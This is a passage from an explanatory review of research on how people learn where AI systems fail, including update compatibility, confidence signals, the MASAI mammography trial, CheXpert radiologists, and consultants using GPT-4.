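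Someone who could choose which objects to test, and who remembered every result, would need about two more tests to find the right pair among three and about six to find it among 45. So a simple pattern can still be found when there are more features. But the players had to take objects as they came and remember the results themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with more complicated patterns with a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the failures.

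Requests to a general assistant have far more than ten features, and nobody gives the user a list of them. If the assistant misreads a contract, the cause might be a table or an unusual definition. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating their diagram experiment with errors tied to something inconspicuous, such as odd characters in the labels. They expect failures that are hard to understand to put people off more than failures on easy tasks.

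Bansal and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features where possible, as a narrow tool does. They also argue that a slightly less accurate system can be the better choice if its failures are easier to learn. Seven years later, the human-factors paper *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### Updates that move the failures

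People who have learned where a system fails may have to start again when the developer releases a new version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

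An update is compatible with a particular user if the new version is still right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers can't keep track of what every user believes, so Bansal and colleagues propose a score that covers all cases:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors.

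An experiment with the Marvin game tested the effect of updates. Players saw 150 objects, and for two groups, an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In one group the update was compatible, so Marvin failed on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. In the other group the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Players with the compatible update did better than those with no update, but players with the incompatible one did worse, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance later stabilized.

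The payoffs show how an improvement can do harm. The table gives average earnings in cents per object, calculated for the worst case, in which the new version errs only on objects that the old version got right. The experiment did not include the 98% version.

| Version | Compatibility | Player follows the old pattern | Player accepts everything | Player knows where this version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
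| Old, 80% accurate | | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| New, 85% accurate | 0.81 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New, 98% accurate | 0.98 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

With the 85% version, a player who sticks to the old pattern loses nearly everything, while one who has learned no pattern gains a cent per object. Even a player who learned the new pattern instantly would gain only 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the second half of the game, which is less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong label out of habit.

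Large improvements are less dangerous. With the 98% version, a player could forget the old pattern, accept everything and still earn more than the best possible player could before the update. Language models have improved this much on some tasks, so the experiment probably overstates the harm that updates do on those tasks.

Ordinary training often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second. The second version always performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score means that the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. (Two hundred examples make for a very crude first version, so updates to real products may well be more compatible than this.)

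Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train for. Bansal and colleagues replace the usual training penalty L with

L + λD,

where D penalises errors only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much these errors count. In their tests, raising λ made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy at first, but high compatibility could require a real sacrifice.

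This remedy is easier to apply to a narrow tool. Its maker can test a new version on the one job it does and keep the old version if the new one fails on different cases. The developer of a general assistant would have to do this for thousands of jobs, and different users depend on different ones. An update meant to improve programming might also change how the assistant summarises contracts, and someone who uses it only for contracts would have no reason to expect the change.

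There seems to be little recent research on how users adapt to such changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which studies systems that learn from their users' feedback, cites earlier evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. It also cites a finding that just telling people a model has changed can help repair trust after a failure. Such a notice gives people a reason to check again, but it doesn't show them where to look. They may also be slow to adjust, since Biswas and colleagues found that people change their beliefs about an assistant only about half as much as the evidence warrants.

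### What people infer from an answer

Learning from failures is slow and sometimes expensive. It would be easier if people could tell from each answer how likely it was to be right. Language models can produce a fairly good signal of this, but people reading their answers usually don't see it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they defined the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 American participants read the model's answer and explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

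The models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's estimates did, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, they were mostly too high. Some of this overestimation may come from the researchers' choice of questions, which covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected GPT-3.5 to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident.

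The choice of questions is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives this as AUC, the score Vafa and colleagues used, on which guessing gets 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
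| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only a little better than chance at judging the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at this than others.

People judged explanations partly by their length. In a second set of experiments, participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones from all three models, although the long ones did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have encouraged this problem by training models on human ratings, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

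The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lower when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

This was a simulation, and nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording was consistently informative. Such an assistant might help people more, because they could learn that "I am not sure" was a reliable warning, or it might help less if they got used to the phrase and stopped noticing it.

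In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matching the wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their choices, because they knew too little about the subjects. Overall, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model would have been right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has something better to replace it with. Marvin's players had a perfect replacement in the "compute" button, and most professionals are somewhere between them and the participants in these experiments.

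All three models are now old. Newer ones are more accurate, but that alone would not make people better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Displays of uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people a more realistic alternative to the AI's answer by letting them follow links or search the web before deciding. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the text with its more uncertain words shaded red.

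None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, and those who saw the diagram also checked links and web pages less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up.

The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, because current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. So the experiment is fair evidence about the displays that developers can easily build today, but it doesn't show that accurate scores would be useless. Each display also used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between groups came from the level of detail.

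Simple sentences about uncertainty or limitations may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Another study they cite found that plain warnings about what language models can't do reduced excessive trust.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that adapts its behaviour to the user's current level of trust instead of its own uncertainty. People made more accurate decisions with it. They rejected good advice less often when their trust was low and accepted bad advice less often when it was high. However, the assistant needed a measure of the user's trust after each interaction, and simple rules for guessing it from the user's behaviour did not work well. Many users would probably get tired of rating their trust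 after every question.

### Abstention, labels and training

A system can also abstain, or give no answer, when it is likely to be wrong. A narrow tool in effect abstains from everything outside its job. A general assistant could abstain whenever its confidence fell below some threshold, but it would also withhold some right answers.

The AUC figures give a rough idea of how many, if we assume that the ratings of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread. GPT-4o mini would have to withhold about a third of its right answers to the trivia questions to withhold three-quarters of its wrong ones. People who relied on their own impression of each answer would have to reject nearly two-thirds of the right answers to catch the same share of the wrong ones.

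We can apply these figures to the illustration at the start, in which a person gets 70% right on each of three tasks and a general assistant gets 90%, 80% and 30%. Suppose both kinds of signal work equally well on all three tasks. Suppose also that when the assistant abstains or the person rejects its answer, the person answers with their usual accuracy.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
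| General assistant, user accepts every answer | 66.7% |
| General assistant, user judges each answer by reading it | about 71% |
| Narrow tool for the first task only | 76.7% |
| General assistant that abstains when its confidence is low | about 77% |
| General assistant, user knows to avoid it for the third task | 80.0% |

In this example, a confidence signal as good as GPT-4o mini's brings the general assistant roughly level with the narrow tool, while people's own impressions close less than half the gap. The example is probably optimistic, because questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the signal may be less accurate on unusual tasks.

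The table also suggests that a single accurate sentence about the third task is more useful than a confidence score on every answer, because the assistant's accuracy in the example differs so much between tasks. A developer could measure and label accuracy on common tasks, but not on everything people might ask. Users also have to recognise which label applies to their own request, and someone with a twelve-page contract may not know whether "unreliable on long contracts" covers it.

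Training can make such labels more concrete. People can practise on a collection of known failures, together with pairs of nearly identical cases in which a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. They see far more failures in an hour this way than they would in normal use, which should help with the kind of learning that Marvin's players found difficult. But in the experiment with management consultants that Gans cites, training in how to write better prompts did not help people with the task that the AI was bad at.

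An office that uses a general assistant for a few recurring tasks could probably get most of a narrow tool's predictability from labels and practice, at least until the next update. Someone who asks it about all kinds of things has to rely mainly on its confidence signals and its declining to answer. Confidence signals already distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than readers do, but there is still little evidence that showing them to people improves their decisions.

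## Results with narrow tools

The evidence on how well people work with narrow tools is mixed, though we would expect them to do well if breadth were the main reason they misjudge AI systems. The results seem to depend more on who does which part of the work than on how narrow the tool is.

The largest body of evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Over 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the first figure may be too high. They found no such signs for the second.

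It is unclear exactly how many of these systems were narrow, because Vaccaro and colleagues classified them by technology (deep learning, simpler models or systems that the experimenters only simulated) and did not record how many tasks each could do. Most were probably narrow, at least as the participants saw them, because people chose between fixed options or gave a number in 336 of the 370 comparisons, and the search for papers ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release.

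In decision tasks, the combination of person and AI fell 0.27 short of the better of the two alone. In the 34 comparisons where people created something, such as a text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead. The difference between decision and creative tasks is statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks is not (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, therefore overstates the result when it describes such combinations as often better than the best of either alone.

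The gain in creative tasks may also be out of date. In those tasks, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually the weaker partner. Language models have improved greatly at writing since mid-2023, so people may now have less to add.

### Who does better alone

Whether combining people with AI helped or hurt depended strongly on which was better at the task alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and AI systems of the same accuracy. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

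Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That may be true, but the same pattern can appear even if people are equally good at judging advice in both cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose also that when the person and the AI disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer half the time if it is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong.

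| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is better | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| AI is better | 70% | 80% | 79% |

The person is just as good at telling right advice from wrong in both rows, but only the first pair beats its better member. People usually have the final say and tend to start from their own answer, which is a good starting point only when they are the stronger partner. The example also fits the meta-analysis's finding that AI improves people's performance more when the AI is better than they are.

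Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answers made no significant difference to any of these results, although researchers have studied both extensively.

A more basic objection is that average scores are the wrong measure. A referee of an earlier version of the paper argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, which barely affect averages. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the final version that a person who catches such errors may be worth having even if the AI is better on average. Few experiments could settle this, because a test of 50 or 100 cases will seldom contain an error that occurs once in a thousand.

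### Work divided in advance

In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to accept it. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

In one experiment, Hemmer and colleagues trained a system to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. The system classified the images it rated itself more likely than the person to get right, and passed the rest to the person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on how to assess each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third experiment, an AI summarised posts and people edited the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's unedited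 summaries (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Three experiments are far too few to show that dividing the work helps in general. Their average gain was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.42 to 0.87. But the first result shows how a system can take over deciding who handles each case. To do this well, it needs a good estimate of its own accuracy, which is easier to check for a narrow tool.

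### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The largest trial of a fixed division of work between people and a narrow tool is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either this double reading or reading with Transpara, an AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on screening.

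Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the marks. The system flagged examinations in roughly the top 1% of risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

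The main question was whether this would leave more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) answers this question. The table combines the results of the two papers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
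|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

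Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result meets the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within the follow-up period without AI. Finding them earlier may save lives, or may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. There is evidence for both. AI did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, and about half of the extra in situ cancers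 were high-grade. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Detecting slow-growing cancers earlier also raises sensitivity without necessarily preventing any interval cancers.

### What made the screening work

The trial reduced workload by giving a second reading mainly to the examinations that Transpara picked out. Standard screening used about 2.1 readings per woman, and screening with AI used about 1.2. A clinic could reduce readings as much without AI by dropping the second reader for nearly everyone, but it would risk missing cancers. To limit that risk, Transpara had to be accurate enough to identify the examinations that needed a second reading.

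The increase in cancers found is harder to explain, because radiologists in the AI group had both the risk scores and the marks. Hernström and colleagues expected the scores to help by making radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to recall women when it was not. The marks could also have helped, by pointing radiologists to something they had overlooked. A trial that gave some radiologists only the scores and others only the marks could separate the two effects.

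Radiologists often overruled the tool. They recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations had the special flag, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This kept false alarms down, and a clinic whose staff followed every flag might get quite different results.

The radiologists may also have learned to use the tool better over time. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, detection rates among the first 80,033 women in the trial were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Together with the final figures, this implies rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the tool and came to trust it more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. But the later group is small enough that the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

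Trials that divided the work differently had different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a more recent meta-analysis, compares MASAI with two of them. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by 4%. In South Korea's AI-STREAM, adding AI to the usual single radiologist raised it by 13.8%. The average of the three trials is a 13% increase, with a margin of error from −17% to 55%, but the meta-analysis advises against using this average because the trials addressed different questions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement tested in ScreenTrustCAD, with AI as a separate third reader. The radiologists did not see its results, but it could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither of them had picked it out. The trials also used different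 software and took place in different countries, so the differences in their results can't all come from how they organised the reading.

In MASAI, the AI's narrow scope helped mainly by making this division possible. The makers could calibrate a single score on a single kind of examination, and the hospital could apply it to nearly every woman without asking radiologists to decide when to consult the AI. But the trial didn't test a broader system, so it can't show that a general model with an equally good score would do worse.

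### Accurate advice that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when people combine their own judgement with a narrow tool's. In the study, 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The tool was CheXpert, a research system from 2019 that gives the probability of each of several conditions. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw its predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results.

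This setting should have helped the radiologists judge how far to trust the tool. The tool had a single purpose, and they learned how it worked, how accurate it was and that it used only the X-ray. Before they started, they looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had worked with AI before, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the tool was inaccurate.

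CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve them. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but worsened them when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

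More information should never make a person's decisions worse on average if they use it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues described their beliefs with the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Odds are another way of writing a probability. For example, 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more often the AI makes a given prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. In a correct calculation, b and d are both 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence accounts for what the radiologist already knows.

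The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, an error the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake can be worse than ignoring the AI. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. It has added no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%.

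| How the radiologist uses the AI's prediction | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Recognises that it rests on the same shadow | 30% |
| Treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight | 62% |
| Treats it as new evidence and gives it half weight | 46% |

The AI estimates a 30% chance that the patient has the condition, but the radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 62% and concludes that the patient probably has it. This is because 30% is well above the usual rate of 10%, so both readings count as evidence for the condition. Undervaluing the AI reduces the error in this case, lowering the radiologist's estimate to 46%. If the AI had noticed something the radiologist hadn't, though, 62% might be right and 46% too low.

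Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting an AI's advice wastes part of its benefit but never makes the advice harmful by itself. Advice can do harm when people also ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where an informative prediction can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much it shares with what they already know. Underweighting isn't limited to radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants in another experiment gave too much weight to their own first assessments, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.

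One limit of the study is that the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. These specialists had seen the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who saw it too, but the results held up when the researchers defined the standard in other ways. Another limit is that CheXpert is an old model. A more accurate one would be unsure less often, and the study suggests that its advice would help more, but radiologists could still count the same evidence twice.

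This result came from giving the radiologist and the tool the same case and leaving the radiologist to combine the two opinions. Low accuracy and broad scope can't explain it, since the tool was more accurate than most of its users and did only one thing. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

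### Wrong advice from a narrow tool

People who give an AI's advice too little weight on average can still follow it when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

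People who rely on a tool sensibly will still accept some wrong answers. But this tool was right only 70% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists seem to have followed it in most of the cases where it was wrong. They may have overestimated its accuracy, as people might with any medical product that a hospital had approved.

The fault may not be specific to AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

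MASAI's radiologists were much more willing to overrule their tool than Dratsch's were. They read the images before seeing the tool's marks, which may have helped them form their own opinion first, though they could see the risk score from the start. They also worked with one real system for many months, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw 40 cases with far more errors than a hospital would normally tolerate. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

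Both experiments show that a narrow tool's limits can still be hard to see. Its users know which task it does, but its accuracy varies from one image to the next, so they are in the position of Gans's blind user.

### An assistant for customer support

A language model can also work as a narrow tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that a software company gave to its customer-support staff. The assistant ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, further trained on the company's support conversations. This training took into account the conversations' outcomes and which workers were top performers, so the assistant learned to suggest replies like those of the best workers. Staff saw its suggestions while they chatted with customers and could use, edit or ignore them.

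The study covered 5,172 workers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15% on average.

The benefit depended heavily on experience. A 2023 version of the paper put the average gain at 14%, but novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34% while experienced and highly skilled workers gained very little. The later version reports that the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Top performers have little to learn from an assistant that imitates them, and its suggestions may sometimes have been worse than what they would have written.

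The gains also depended on the type of problem, and were largest for moderately rare ones. Workers could already handle common problems, and for very rare ones the assistant had few past conversations to learn from. In terms of Gans's bridge, these gains appeared where the assistant had enough pylons and the workers didn't. The assistant's value depends on how much better it is than the person using it, so a company that judged it only by its accuracy might wrongly expect it to help most with common problems, where it has the most examples.

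Training on one company's conversations made the assistant more accurate than new workers, and this seems to explain much of the result. Its narrow scope made this training practical and kept nearly every suggestion about the job at hand. With both the assistant and CheXpert, the AI advised and a person decided, as is usual, so the division of work can't explain why only the assistant helped. Perhaps support staff found the advice easier to judge. A worker can read a suggested reply and see whether it answers the customer's question, but a probability next to an X-ray gives a radiologist much less to check. New workers also had less knowledge of their own, so they had fewer chances to combine it badly with the advice.

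The researchers did not measure how well the assistant would do alone, so the study shows augmentation but can't show synergy. They also did not include a group of workers with a general assistant. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and a stronger model with access to the same company documents might do as well without the special training, or might help experienced workers more than this assistant did.

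## Results with general-purpose assistants

Users of a general assistant have more to decide than the customer-support staff did, because they choose what to ask and how to ask it, as well as how much of the answer to keep. Since 2023, several experiments have tested how well people make these choices in realistic work. In most of them the researchers set the tasks, so the results don't show whether people would choose suitable tasks for the assistant themselves.

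### Consultants on both sides of the boundary

The best known of these is the experiment Gans cites, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The journal version of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, came out in March 2026, but the experiment took place in 2023 and used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April that year. The consultants used it through a company platform that worked much like ChatGPT.

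About half the participants (385) worked on a new product. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and plan its launch. The work was split into 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into customer groups and drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a business case about a company with several brands. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth.

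The researchers tried both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand. It handled the product tasks well with simple instructions. The researchers designed the brand case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Even with the interview notes, GPT-4 missed the significance of these details and reached the wrong conclusion.

Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly split each half into three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

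| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

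On the product tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by about 30% without training and 34% with it, as graded by business students. Design students with experience in footwear graded the same answers and found even larger gains. When the design students rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gains were smaller, at 12% to 14%.

Weaker consultants seem to have gained the most. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, those in the bottom half on the opening task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they appear to compare AI users' scores on the main task with the same people's scores on the opening task, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. A comparison with the bottom half of the group without AI would be fairer.

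On the brand case, the share of consultants who made the wrong recommendation rose from about 15% without AI to 29% with GPT-4 and 40% with GPT-4 and training. A simple model gives an idea of how many were misled. Suppose GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, a fraction f of consultants adopted its answer, and the rest did as well as people without AI. Accuracy is then

84.5% × (1 − f).

This matches the results if f is 16% in the group with GPT-4 alone and 29% in the group with training. So the losses probably came from a minority of consultants who accepted GPT-4's recommendation of the wrong brand.

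Separate graders, who didn't know the right answer, judged how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones written without AI scored about 6. The figure for GPT-4 is rough because it relies on a comparison with only about 20 people who got the case wrong without AI. A manager who took good writing as a sign of good analysis would often have preferred the wrong advice.

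### Why the consultants did not see the problem coming

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that consultants could not easily have known which tasks were beyond GPT-4. Language models have abilities their developers did not plan, and those abilities change quickly. Developers give users little guidance, and wrong answers can look as plausible as right ones. In the brand case, the spreadsheet also seemed to contain everything necessary, so an analysis of it alone looked finished.

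The consultants' own experience would not have led them to expect GPT-4 to fail either. Nearly 85% of those without AI solved the case, so it was not especially hard for people in their job. If they judged how hard it was for AI by how hard it was for humans, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest people do, they would have expected GPT-4 to solve it too. They had also done the opening case without AI, so they had no earlier chance in the experiment to see GPT-4 fail at this kind of work. They had only one case in which to learn where their AI failed, while players of the Marvin game needed dozens of objects.

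Still, no consultant was asked to tell the two kinds of task apart. Each did either the product tasks or the brand case. The main evidence that they misjudged GPT-4 is that their accuracy fell, but some may have suspected it was unreliable and used it anyway to save effort. This is less likely because the firm rewarded good work rather than speed, but it is still possible. A more direct test would be to give the same people both kinds of task and ask them to predict, before each one, whether the AI would help.

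The training taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, but not when to avoid using it. It slightly improved the quality of the product tasks. On the brand case, people with training were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had GPT-4 but no training, and they finished almost five minutes sooner. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy runs from about 23 points worse to 1 point better, so the training may or may not have reduced accuracy, but it almost certainly didn't improve it much. Perhaps people who felt more skilled at using the assistant also trusted it more.

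The experiment also doesn't show how much of a consultant's work lies outside the boundary. The researchers picked 18 tasks that suited GPT-4 and one that didn't, and the proportions in a normal week may differ. The gains were measured in quality scores and the loss in accuracy, so a firm can't subtract one from the other without deciding what a wrong recommendation costs. In consulting, one bad recommendation could easily cost more than many good press releases are worth.

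### A substitute for a colleague

The case for breadth is stronger when people need knowledge from outside their own speciality. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by several of the same researchers, reports an experiment conducted between May and July 2024 with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, some in research and development (R&D) and others in commercial jobs. In a one-day online workshop, each person or team proposed a solution to a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming.

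The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Every pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. The assistant ran on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop, and its users had an hour of training. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

| | Gain in quality over one person without AI (standard deviations) | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
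|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. AI raised the average for pairs by only 0.15, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), compared with 0.37 for people working alone. The researchers suggest a rough interpretation in which 0.15 of the solo gain is help that a pair would also benefit from, and the other 60% may be a substitute for what a colleague would have contributed. Another possible explanation is that pairs had less room to improve.

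*The Cybernetic Teammate* puts some weight on the last figure in the table, because a company may care more about a few outstanding ideas than about the average. But a pair uses up two people's time. If two people worked separately with AI, each with a 7.7% chance of a top proposal, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%,

almost the same as for a pair with AI. So the results don't show that people are more likely to produce outstanding ideas with AI if they work together. The company would still have to recognise the better of the two separate proposals, which may be harder than it sounds.

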